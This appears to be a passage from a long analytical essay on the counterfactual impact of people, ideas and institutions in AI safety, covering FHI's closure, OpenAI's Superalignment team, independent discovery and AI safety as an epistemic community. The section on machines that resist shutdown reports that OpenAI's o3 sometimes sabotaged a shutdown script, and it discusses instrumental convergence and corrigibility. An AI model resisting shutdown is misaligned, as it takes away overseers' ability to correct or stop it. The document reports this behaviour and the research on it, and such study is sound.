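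This is good evidence that AI governance research no longer needed Oxford by 2021, but it doesn't show that the research could have started without a place like FHI, at a time when few funders wanted to pay for it. The governance researchers also built a new institution, so they didn't have to work without one. The closure probably did more damage to the training of newcomers. The freeze also stopped FHI from taking on new research scholars, and nobody can list the people who would have entered the field through that programme.

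Two episodes while FHI was open separate the channels better than its closure does. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes a COVID-19 forecasting project that its leader, Jan Kulveit, wanted to extend to the whole world. A donor offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because the project needed outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018, and Sandberg reports that a large part of it went unspent because the faculty limited hiring. In both cases the ideas and the money were there, and the host institution was the obstacle. These accounts come mainly from FHI's side, and Oxford answered Ough's detailed questions with a general statement.

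The closure was also not random. Staff blamed the faculty's bureaucracy, but a former colleague, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the scholars programme, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. According to The Decoder, FHI's final report accepts that preventing the closure might have required more effort on university politics. Bostrom's habit of protecting research from other demands may have led to both FHI's best work and its closure. If so, an analyst cannot treat the closure as an outside event.

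### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Gizmodo (2024), citing Wired, reported that other research groups would absorb the work and that John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, would lead research on the risks of more powerful models. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including Schulman.

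Leike, who had previously worked at FHI, joined the rival company Anthropic. He announced that his new team would continue several of the same lines of research, including "weak-to-strong generalisation", which studies how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Schulman also joined Anthropic, for about six months, and Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. At least part of the research therefore outlasted the team, but it moved with its leader to an employer that already wanted such work, so it is hard to say whether the idea, Leike or Anthropic kept it going.

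Whether the team still exists in name is a poor guide to what OpenAI lost, because a company can dissolve a team but keep all its members, or keep the name after the best researchers have left. OpenAI later disbanded its mission alignment team, a different group that promoted the company's stated aim of benefiting humanity, and transferred all seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

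The causes of the break-up are an even bigger problem. When he resigned, Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to his sources, the company never gave the team the computing power it had publicly promised. If OpenAI's safety research declined after May 2024, the reason could be the missing people, the missing team, or the low priority that had already left the team short of resources and helped drive its leaders out.

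In both the FHI and OpenAI cases, the growth of the field could hide a loss. The field's staff nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so almost any line of research would have attracted more papers after these events than before. An analyst would need to compare each group with a similar one that stayed open. For FHI, the nearest match is Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Sandberg calls a sibling. But Ó hÉigeartaigh left FHI's administration to become the Centre's first executive director, and the Centre may have gained staff or donors as FHI declined. Even a perfect match would provide only one pair, while the study of life scientists used 452 deaths.

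It would be easier to answer a narrower question, whether an idea spread independently of the team that developed it. For weak-to-strong generalisation, an analyst could count later papers by the original researchers at their new employers, by those who stayed at OpenAI, and by people who had never worked with either group. If outsiders soon wrote most of the papers, the idea was spreading without the original researchers. If Leike and his former colleagues wrote nearly all of them, it probably still depended on that group. The counts would not show what would have happened if the team had survived.

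### A cutoff design for fellowships

Organisations that run AI safety fellowships could use their admissions decisions to get better evidence of how the fellowships affect careers. Suppose a programme scores its applicants and accepts everyone above a certain score. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, so a sharp difference in their later careers is probably due to the fellowship. This method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, avoids comparing fellows with the average rejected applicant, who was weaker to begin with.

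In an invented example, the programme follows 40 applicants on each side of the cutoff for three years.

| | Just above | Just below |
|---|---|---|
| Took up a fellowship | 36 of 40 (90%) | 4 of 40 (10%), from the waiting list |
| Working on AI policy three years later | 24 of 40 (60%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |

The gap in careers between people just above and just below the cutoff is 15 percentage points. Being above the cutoff raised the chance of taking up a fellowship by 80 points, so the estimated effect of the fellowship is 15/0.8, or about 19 points. A programme that looked only at its 36 fellows would probably take credit for most of their careers, even though nearly half of the people just below the cutoff ended up in the same kind of work.

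With 40 people on each side, the 15-point gap could plausibly reflect anything from a 7-point loss to a 37-point gain. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size would require about 170 people on each side. The programme could include applicants further from the cutoff, but they would be less alike. Pooling several years or fellowships would be better, if they used similar scoring and recorded the same outcomes.

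The design fails if selectors adjust scores to get favoured applicants over the cutoff. A programme can guard against this by finalising the scores before it sets the cutoff, and by checking that people on both sides had similar careers before they applied. It could also choose at random among applicants its selectors cannot confidently rank, which would be a true experiment and almost as fair as deciding by half a point. Either way, the programme has to keep in touch with the people it rejects, so it should ask for their consent to be contacted when they apply.

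Comparing applicants just above and just below a fellowship's admission cutoff would measure what the institution adds to a person's career. But a fellowship combines training, a salary, contacts and a respected name, and this comparison cannot separate their effects. A programme could learn more by offering the training alone to a random half of those who narrowly missed out. If the people offered training did as well as the fellows, the salary, contacts and name would look less important.

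The study would not show whether the fellows changed any laws. It could also overstate how much the fellowship increased the number of people working on AI policy. The 80 people in the example hold 42 AI policy jobs between them, but if employers would have filled the same number of jobs without the fellowship, it changed only who held them. Finally, the estimate applies only to applicants near the cutoff. Critics and defenders mostly argue about the influence of people like Matheny and Buchanan, who would probably have been far above it.

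## Independent rediscovery as evidence about an idea's importance

If one researcher hadn't had an idea, another might have, just as another applicant might have filled a fellow's job. When two people reach an idea independently, removing one still leaves the other's version, so the first author's counterfactual impact was mainly to make the idea available sooner. Sociologists call such a discovery a multiple, and one with a single discoverer a singleton.

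### The case for inevitability

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Floyd Allport's *Social Change* (1924), an analysis of Ogburn's wider theory, summarises the reasoning that the existing culture is the real "mother of invention" because it supplies the materials and concepts.

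The Psychologist illustrates the argument with the electric lamp, which Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan each patented in 1879. On this view, if either man had never been born, we would have had the same lamp under a different name.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) that multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one person, are the normal case, and that singletons, discoveries made only once, need explaining. John Hedley Brooke, writing in the London Review of Books, reports one of Merton's better arguments: scientists worry so much about priority because they expect somebody else to make the same discovery. In Brooke's summary, singletons were "merely forestalled multiples".

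That claim is hard to refute, because whenever only one person makes a discovery, its defenders can say that rivals gave up. Scientists may also hurry because they wrongly believe they have rivals.

Critics also dispute whether the discoveries grouped together on these lists are the same. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that such lists treat a class of inventions as one invention. Two steamboats with different engines count as a multiple if the discovery is "the steamboat", but not if it is a particular way of driving the paddles. The historian Thomas Kuhn studied a dozen people who supposedly discovered the conservation of energy in the early nineteenth century, and found that they had said quite different things. Every contributor looks replaceable when the outcome is described loosely, whether it is a discovery or a clause in a law.

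### What chance alone would produce

Multiples can be common even if nothing is inevitable. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed this with a simple model, which the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed and tested from 1978. Suppose many people each have a small, independent chance of reaching a given idea. The number who reach it then follows a Poisson distribution:

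P(k discoverers) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Here μ is the average number of discoverers per idea. The table compares the result for μ = 1 with 264 multiples that Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber collected.

| Discoverers per idea | Ideas out of 1,000 in the model | People who discovered them | Merton's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 0 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | 368 | Not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 368 | 179 |
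| 3 | 61 | 184 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 61 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 4 | 11 |

The fit is good except in the last row, where Merton found more cases than the model predicts, probably because some ideas are much easier to reach than others. The fit is also less impressive than it looks, because nobody can count undiscovered ideas and so Price and Simonton could fit the model only to the multiples.

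If the model is roughly right, it undermines Ogburn and Thomas's conclusion. In the model, 37% of the available ideas have no discoverer, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. A historian could therefore compile a long list of ideas discovered more than once, even though more than a third of the ideas were never discovered.

The table also shows that it matters whether we count ideas or people. Of the 632 ideas that somebody finds, 368 (58%) have a single discoverer, but 632 of the 1,000 discoverers (63%) share their idea with somebody else. This is because an idea with three discoverers counts once among the ideas and three times among the people.

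So the chance that a researcher is replaceable depends on how we picked the researcher:

- A funder is considering someone who will certainly reach a particular idea. Everyone else's chances are unaffected, so the probability that somebody else would reach it without this person is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%.
- A historian picks an idea that somebody has already found and asks whether its first discoverer had a backup. The answer is 264/632, or 42%.
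- If the historian somehow knows that nobody else would ever have reached the idea, the answer is zero.

The 58% and 63% figures are therefore compatible. But it would be a mistake to claim that, of the 58% of ideas that really have one discoverer, 63% would have been found anyway.

### Rivals who stopped looking

We rarely know how many people would have reached an idea on their own, because the first publication preempts the others, and most of them leave no record.

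Suppose two people would each find an idea at a random point in the same ten years, but the slower one publishes only if they are less than a year behind. The chance that both publish is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Of the 184 ideas in the table with two discoverers, about 35 would look like multiples and the other 149 like singletons.

Counts of published multiples are therefore low. *How common is independent discovery?* describes a search by Bikard for pairs of papers that other scientists often cite together in the same parenthesis, a sign that both contain the same idea. The search found 10,927 pairs among the 29.3 million papers in PubMed, a medical database. This naively suggests that about 0.03% of papers are multiples, but the search could only find pairs that are often cited, and most papers get few citations. It also couldn't find abandoned papers.

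Researchers who independently develop the same idea as another team sometimes say so in print. In a footnote to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention that they had developed a method for measuring the importance of a network's parts at the same time as another team, and had adopted that team's name for it. They had a different result to publish, so they had a paper in which to mention this. If the method had been their only result, they might have dropped the project and left no public record of it.

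### From a rival's speed to a delay

It is usually more useful to ask how much later the idea would have appeared without its first discoverer. If rivals would together reach it at a rate of λ per year, the expected delay is 1/λ years. With three rivals at a rate of 0.1 each, λ is 0.3 and the expected delay is about 3.3 years. The chance that the idea is still missing after t years is e^(−λt), or 22% after five years in this example.

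In the Poisson model, a mean of one rival per decade is a rate of 0.1 a year. The chance of a rediscovery within the decade is again 63%, but the expected delay is ten years, so even an idea that is likely to be rediscovered can arrive very late.

Uncertainty about the rediscovery rate strongly affects the expected delay. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that rivals were close, with a rate of 1 per year, or hardly trying, with a rate of 0.05 per year. The expected delays are one year and 20 years, which average 10.5 years. Averaging the rates first gives 0.525 per year and an incorrect delay of 1.9 years. Most of the first discoverer's expected impact comes from the possibility that nobody else was close.

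An independent rediscovery gives the analyst one real observation, the gap between the two dates. But an early discovery doesn't speed up a field if everyone ignores it. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and hardly anyone took them up until 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak published similar results within months of one another. Historians disagree about how independent the three were, but on the usual account Mendel was 34 years ahead and biology gained little from his work until theirs appeared.

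### Independent of whom?

If the second person to propose an idea heard it in the first person's talk, neither proposal would have happened without the first person. So the analyst has to check when each began work, whom they cite and thank, and which teachers, employers or correspondents they shared. Differences in the details are good evidence of independence, and shared mistakes are good evidence against it.

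Rediscovery is harder to interpret when both people drew on a common source. If Alice and Bob both built on Carol's paper, Alice was still replaceable, because Bob would have got there without her, but Carol may not have been. So Bob's independence from Alice is enough to reduce Alice's counterfactual impact, but claiming that the idea was "in the air" requires that he was independent of Carol too.

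### Machines that resist shutdown

People in AI safety often present the danger of machines that resist being switched off, or that gather resources, as something many thinkers noticed separately. The best-known names are these:

| Author and year | What they argued | Link to earlier authors |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1951 | Machines would probably outstrip people and take control | Named Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* |
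| Norbert Wiener, 1960 | People may be unable to stop a fast machine in time, so its purpose must be the right one | Had met Turing in 1947 |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent" machine would design better ones, and people would need it to stay docile | Had worked under Turing on wartime codebreaking |
| Steve Omohundro, 2008 | Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and acquire resources | Thanked Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already writing about AI risk |
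| Nick Bostrom, 2012 | The same, as a general thesis called "instrumental convergence" | Cited Omohundro |

The five discoveries on this list were not all independent. Turing credited a novelist, Good was Turing's colleague, and Bostrom openly built on Omohundro's work. Among the later authors, Wiener has the best claim to independence, because his argument came from thinking about automatic control and differs from Turing's.

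The list also mixes several ideas. In a 1951 radio talk, Turing imagined people keeping machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", which assumes that the machines wouldn't resist. Wiener's machine is too fast to stop in time, but it doesn't resist either. Omohundro made an argument that neither of them had made. He used the example of a chess-playing robot to argue that even a machine with a harmless goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't win once it is off.

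Somebody else would very probably have made the same point soon. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook credits Marvin Minsky with the idea that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. In the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, though Good and Minsky both advised the film's makers, so HAL isn't clearly an independent example. Yudkowsky was working on closely related questions in the early 2000s.

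The delay also has a rough upper limit of about 17 years, the time between Omohundro's paper and 2025. That year Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. Even if nobody had predicted this behaviour, people running such models would have started to notice it around then, but without a theory to explain it and with much less time to prepare.

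Later people and institutions used that time to develop the idea. Bostrom named it, stated it more carefully and brought it to a large audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His Future of Humanity Institute also helped to make the subject respectable. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues, mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned the idea into a technical problem they called corrigibility, which is how to design a system that doesn't resist correction. Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved that, in a broad class of simple decision problems, most goals make it optimal to keep options open, which usually means staying switched on.

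Turing was the first to give this warning, but more than half a century passed before anyone had a research programme on the subject, so he seems to have done very little to speed up the technical work.

### Learning from human preferences

Preference learning offers a clearer case of independent discovery. Good behaviour is hard to write down as a formula, but people can often say which of two attempts is better. Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a system from such comparisons. In September 2011, two teams presented versions of it at the same European conference. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag worked in France, and Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues worked in Germany. They submitted their papers in the same round, so neither team could have copied the other's published version.

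The French team had an expert compare whole behaviours, while the German team mostly compared single actions by simulating what would follow. Both teams belonged to a European research community already interested in learning from preferences, so they may have shared sources. Still, either team could have started the subject without the other.

Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* in 2017. It is not a rediscovery, since they cited the earlier work and wrote that their method followed the same basic approach as Akrour's. A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns to give each clip a score R that predicts these choices:

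P(person prefers A to B) = e^(R(A)) / (e^(R(A)) + e^(R(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is about 73%. The system then practises behaviour that scores highly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

The formula itself was also discovered independently more than once. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model, after two Americans who published it in 1952, but the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used it in 1929 to rank chess players.

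Christiano and his colleagues made the approach work at a larger scale, with deep neural networks and much harder tasks. Three months later, in September 2017, a team from the University of Texas and the US Army's research laboratory posted Deep TAMER, which trained a deep network to play a bowling game from a person's live feedback. Deep TAMER used ratings, where Christiano's team had used comparisons, and extended a method that one member of the Texas and Army team had helped to develop in 2008. If the outcome is defined as deep networks learning from human feedback, the paper by Christiano's team may have brought it forward by only a few months.

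The same thing happened when researchers applied these methods to language. In September 2019 an OpenAI team that included Christiano used human comparisons to train a model to summarise text. That month a group led from Darmstadt, where Fürnkranz had worked on the 2011 method, published a summariser trained on a score learned from human ratings. The overlap suggests that each group was replaceable, but it doesn't show that the whole subject was inevitable, because both could draw on the older research.

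The people and the institution mattered more in the next step. OpenAI had large language models, money to pay people to compare their answers, and staff, including Christiano and Leike, who had been working on the method for years. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an untreated model more than 100 times larger. It used similar methods for ChatGPT later that year. Another company would probably have done this too, but a university group with the same idea could not have, because it had no comparable model to train.

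### Two essays on neurons, a few weeks apart

A recent pair shows how hard it is to judge independence, even when everything happened within a year. Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks compute their answers. Many researchers had given up on studying individual neurons, the obvious units, because a neuron often seems to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that reacted to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

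In October 2026 Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence for superposition and that researchers could study neurons directly. On 23 November *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gave its own reasons for going back to neurons. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire, and Shone and Dunlap did their research at Anthropic.

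Cammarata's essay has a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored. Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford, had argued in January that neurons were as good a basis for this work as the features that sparse autoencoders learn.

| Work | Date (2026) | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | January | Neurons needed to explain how a model matches verbs to subjects | About 200 reproduce nearly all of the behaviour |
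| Cammarata | October | Jobs per neuron, counting positive and negative activations separately | About 90% have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | 10 November | Effect of removing weak activations | Removing the weakest 92.2% raises the model's prediction error by 2.9% |
| Shone and Dunlap | 23 November | Cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

All four reach the broad conclusion that neurons are worth studying, but their specific claims differ. A neuron that contributed "John" to one answer and "Tuesday" to another could pass Shone and Dunlap's test, because it never added both at once, but by Cammarata's count it might have two functions.

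The groups are also connected through earlier work. Cammarata and Chris Olah found the original example of superposition in 2019 and published it in 2020 with several colleagues, including Shan Carter. Olah and Carter later wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team (*Circuits Updates*, 2024), and Olah is also an author of Anthropic (2025). Shone and Dunlap cite the 2020 paper, and a 2023 paper that Cammarata co-wrote at OpenAI, among the reasons researchers had moved away from neurons. Their example of a neuron that adds "John" includes an automated description from a 2024 project at Transluce, where Arora works.

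So this isn't a multiple discovery of the kind Ogburn and Thomas had in mind, in which strangers reach the same result. A narrower question is whether Shone and Dunlap worked independently of the October essay. They published less than eight weeks after it, when it was already well known. A few years ago, such a short gap would have been good evidence that they had started before the essay appeared. It is weaker evidence now that AI agents can run many of the experiments, as they did for Tigges and colleagues. Dated code or project notes from before October would settle whether they had started earlier.

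Cammarata's impact can be partly judged without that answer. Arora and colleagues' paper would still have been public without the essay, so the essay can't have made the general claim public any sooner. It is less clear what would have happened if Cammarata had never worked in the field, because the 2020 paper helped create the view that all these researchers were arguing against.

The essay's distinctive contribution probably came from who wrote it. The writer had helped to find the original evidence and now thought it had been an error, which gave the essay an authority that Shone and Dunlap could not have supplied. It also went viral, which a conference paper making a similar case had not obviously done.

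Agreement between related groups also doesn't show that they are right. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of removing weak activations on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Whether that counts as "clean" depends on whether the share or the total number of neurons matters for understanding the model.

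### How much was inevitable

An idea can be inevitable in general form even if its timing, details and adoption are not. Several people proposed compute thresholds in 2023, so the general idea didn't depend on any one of them, but the US and the EU still chose thresholds that differed by a factor of ten. Likewise, somebody would have trained language models on human preferences, but the companies that did it first decided whose preferences to collect and what questions to ask.

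When an idea is about safety, the timing of its discovery can matter more than it seems to. A four-year delay in developing a method for testing AI models could mean that companies release several generations of models without it, whereas the same delay to a theorem in pure mathematics may do very little harm.

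## AI safety as an epistemic community

Many of the people who proposed compute thresholds in 2023 had worked together, written papers together or taken money from the same funder. Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community if its members also share certain beliefs, and they study its ideas, people and institutions as a single cause.

The standard definition comes from *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), which opened a journal issue on how governments coordinate policy. It defines an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" who can claim authority on policy questions in that domain.

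### Four features and three steps

Members share four things:

- Values, which give them a reason to act.
- Causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field, and therefore about which policies would work.
- Notions of validity, meaning criteria for judging whether a claim counts as knowledge.
- A common policy enterprise, or set of practices aimed at the same problems, presumably because they think this will make people better off.

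Economists as a whole are a profession, because they share methods but no single set of values. Haas says a narrower school, such as the Keynesians, could be an epistemic community. Interest groups share values but not causal beliefs. Haas expects that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on.

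In his account, such a community gains influence in three steps:

1. Uncertainty. A crisis or an unfamiliar technical problem leaves officials unable to predict the results of their choices, or even to tell what is in their own interest, so they ask specialists.
2. Interpretation. The specialists explain causes and effects, and point out which options are not viable. Officials still choose, but from a shorter list.
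3. Institutionalisation. Members take posts in ministries and advisory bodies, so their views affect later decisions too. They tend to keep this influence until another crisis casts doubt on their advice.

Haas accepts that some officials consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. He also accepts that when experts split into opposing camps, politics usually determines the outcome.

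### The arms control precedent

Around 1960 a group of American strategists and scientists, several of them at RAND, argued that defences against nuclear missiles could make war more likely. A country that could shield its cities might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through the shield. Many leaders found this hard to accept. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson's team put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected the idea that defensive weapons were the problem. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites.

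Adler (1992) traces the treaty to this group. The order of events supports him. Members published the argument years before either government acted on it, some took posts under President Kennedy, and American negotiators then made it to the Soviets. Scientists from the two countries had also discussed it at private meetings. But missile defences were very expensive and didn't work well, so both governments had another reason to limit them.

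The case also has a weakness common in this literature. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objects that most research examines single cases and focuses on scientists. If researchers pick only cases in which experts seem to have mattered, they cannot tell how often similar experts fail.

### How the AI safety community sustains itself

Ahmed and colleagues, in their 2024 ethnography, describe AI safety as an epistemic community with roots in effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future. They examined four sites of its culture:

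- Online forums and career advice. Newcomers read the same books and posts, and advisers help them find work in the field.
- Forecasting. Members estimate when very powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.
- Research. Members share and discuss papers on their own forums, often before or instead of publishing them in journals.
- Prize competitions. Funders pay for good answers to questions they have chosen.

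A prize offered in 2022 shows how hard it is to judge whether the community is open to criticism. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI. This encouraged people to disagree with the fund, but the fund would also decide which arguments were good.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and its Future Fund closed, but the field kept growing quickly. The community evidently didn't need that institution, though it still had Open Philanthropy's money, and ChatGPT came out the same month.

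### Testing the four features

AI safety fits Haas's first feature, shared values, if it includes only people who work mainly on preventing catastrophes, but much less well if it includes everyone who uses the word "safety". Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls the word a boundary object, a term that different groups can use together without agreeing on its definition. Biden's order used it for matters ranging from civil rights and lost jobs to biological weapons. Frazier similarly says that membership depends on shared concerns and has no formal requirements, and he thinks it is impossible to define the community precisely.

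The core members also share causal beliefs that most other AI specialists do not know well. One is instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis about why machines might resist being switched off. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that 63% were unfamiliar with the term. Experts who were more familiar with such concepts tended to be more concerned about risk. The paper suggests that sceptics may not have read the literature, but the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried are more likely to read it. Either way, the result supports treating AI safety as narrower than the AI profession, and it means that members cannot claim to speak for AI experts in general.

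Shared notions of validity are the weakest of the four. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many researchers publish on LessWrong, a discussion forum, or release papers without peer review. Models change so fast that three months can be too long to wait. Transformer's criticism is more credible because most of its funding comes from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. In 2023 the AI researcher David Krueger listed the reasons that colleagues outside universities gave for avoiding the usual conferences and journals: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Ahmed and colleagues had found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, so *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes rules for verifying and disclosing results.

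Haas's definition allows a community to have informal standards, as long as its members agree among themselves on how to judge claims. But informal standards could keep the AI safety community from getting the recognition that he also requires. Some governments have clearly recognized it. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) notes that the American and British institutes hired Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two leading safety researchers. Such hiring is also the third step of Haas's mechanism.

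Members broadly agree on a common policy enterprise of testing models, securing them and reporting on them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets out what researchers from many countries agree on, but because it was written to record agreement, it does not show how much they disagree about other matters.

### Too much disagreement, or too much conviction

Some critics think the members disagree too much to count as one community. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus on what makes a research topic part of the field. Prominent members also disagree about whole research programmes. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called enthusiasm for one branch of interpretability research "misguided".

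Adler's study suggests that this isn't fatal. The arms controllers were several factions with enough in common to oppose the same rivals. Members probably need to agree only about the question officials are asking. AI safety researchers agree much more about testing models than about pausing AI development, and governments have set up testing institutes but have not imposed a pause. Haas's theory would predict this. But testing is also far cheaper than a pause, so governments might have made the same choices whatever the experts thought.

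A second criticism is that moral commitment unites the members more than tested knowledge does. Ahmed and colleagues write that the community's culture fuses moral convictions with knowledge claims. Transformer describes a paper warning that research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, could repeat the mistakes of ape-language research 50 years ago. Researchers who badly wanted to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behavior. According to the paper, a close-knit group that already expects dangerous AI could make the same error.

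Haas would not count moral conviction against the group, since shared values are part of his definition. The better test is whether members change their minds when the evidence goes against them. Some have done so about research. Nick Cammarata, for example, publicly abandoned a view of neural networks that he had helped to establish. Leaving a policy debate would be a much larger concession, and there is no well-known case of the community doing so. Its central predictions about very powerful AI have also been hard to test, because such systems did not exist when members made the predictions.

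Haas studies how much influence experts have, whether or not they are right. A group could therefore meet his definition, change a law and still be wrong about the danger.

### Influence that did not last

By May 2024 Frazier had no doubt that the community existed. He saw its influence in a Senate working group's plan for AI policy, which included a section on guarding against AI risks, and in concerns that officials in the US, the UK, the EU and Japan had taken up. He was less sure that any of this mattered, because regulation did not seem to have changed the AI companies' long-term ambitions. He left open whether the community was a movement that could win public support or only a collection of people with vague worries.

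Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, used Haas's theory to explain why the AI safety community failed to achieve lasting influence in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. He found that it had many features of an epistemic community, and blamed great-power competition for its failure. In the United States, the Biden administration was receptive at first, but political division, pressure to deregulate and strategic rivalry then pushed safety aside. In China, experts held positions in official institutions, but the government put ideological conformity and national security first.

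Great-power competition is only part of the explanation, because it also helped some of the community's proposals, apparently those that also hurt a rival. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips mainly to compete with China, and many people in AI safety supported the restrictions because they limit who can build the most powerful models.

China's case is also less bleak than Kalish's conclusion suggests. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a small group of Chinese scientists began raising safety concerns in the late 2010s. Taking part in the Bletchley Park summit and signing an international statement on extinction risk helped make the subject respectable in China. A group with foreign contacts then created a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes. The community had gained an institution, but the government still ranked safety below economic growth.

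Five years before Kalish, *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied Cross's list of conditions for expert influence. Experts have the most influence when an issue is uncertain and prominent, they have access to decision-makers, the policy field is coherent, policy is at an early or technical stage, and they are more credible and united than their competitors. AI policy met most of these conditions in 2023. By 2025 it had become a partisan dispute, and experts had much less control over how officials understood the problem.

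### Two rival explanations for 2023 to 2026

Haas's theory has two well-known rivals. The first is the advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientist Paul Sabatier proposed in the late 1980s. In this framework, alliances of officials, researchers, lobbyists and journalists compete over a policy for a decade or more. Evidence rarely changes a coalition's core beliefs, but its secondary beliefs, such as which policy tools to use, change more easily. Major shifts usually follow outside events, such as an election that puts another coalition in power.

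John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely separate streams, in which problems attract attention, specialists develop proposals, and political moods and governments change. When the streams come together, a policy window opens and an advocate with a proposal ready can get it adopted.

Haas complained that research on small policy networks, including work by Sabatier and Kingdon, seldom identified members' shared causal beliefs or measured their influence. But Sabatier's and Kingdon's theories can explain reversals more easily than his own.

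| Event | Epistemic community | Advocacy coalitions | Policy streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Uncertain officials adopt the experts' account of the problem | A coalition that already holds these beliefs is in power | ChatGPT creates a problem while proposals are ready and the president is receptive |
| Trump's revocation, January 2025 | Unexpected, unless the experts have been discredited or have lost their posts | A rival coalition wins power and removes what conflicts with its core beliefs | The politics change and the window closes, but the proposals survive |
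| White House accord, September 2026 | New uncertainty sends officials back to the experts | The coalition in power changes its methods but keeps its core beliefs | New problems open a window for any proposal that suits the politics, whoever promotes it |

All three theories can explain the 2023 order. The evidence about its origins slightly favours advocacy coalitions, because Buchanan and his colleagues were interested in computing power before RAND testified. In Haas's account, experts teach uncertain officials something new, whereas here they may have been helping officials who already agreed with them.

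Advocacy coalitions explain the revocation best. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so he can't have been reacting to how it had worked under his administration. His officials then described their aims in terms of competition. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios recalled that Vice President JD Vance had used a 2025 speech in Paris to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), said America was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence".

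Haas's third step partly succeeded, however, because the community kept some of its expertise inside the government even after it lost the order. The American institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Transformer still described Christiano as the center's head of safety well after the change of government.

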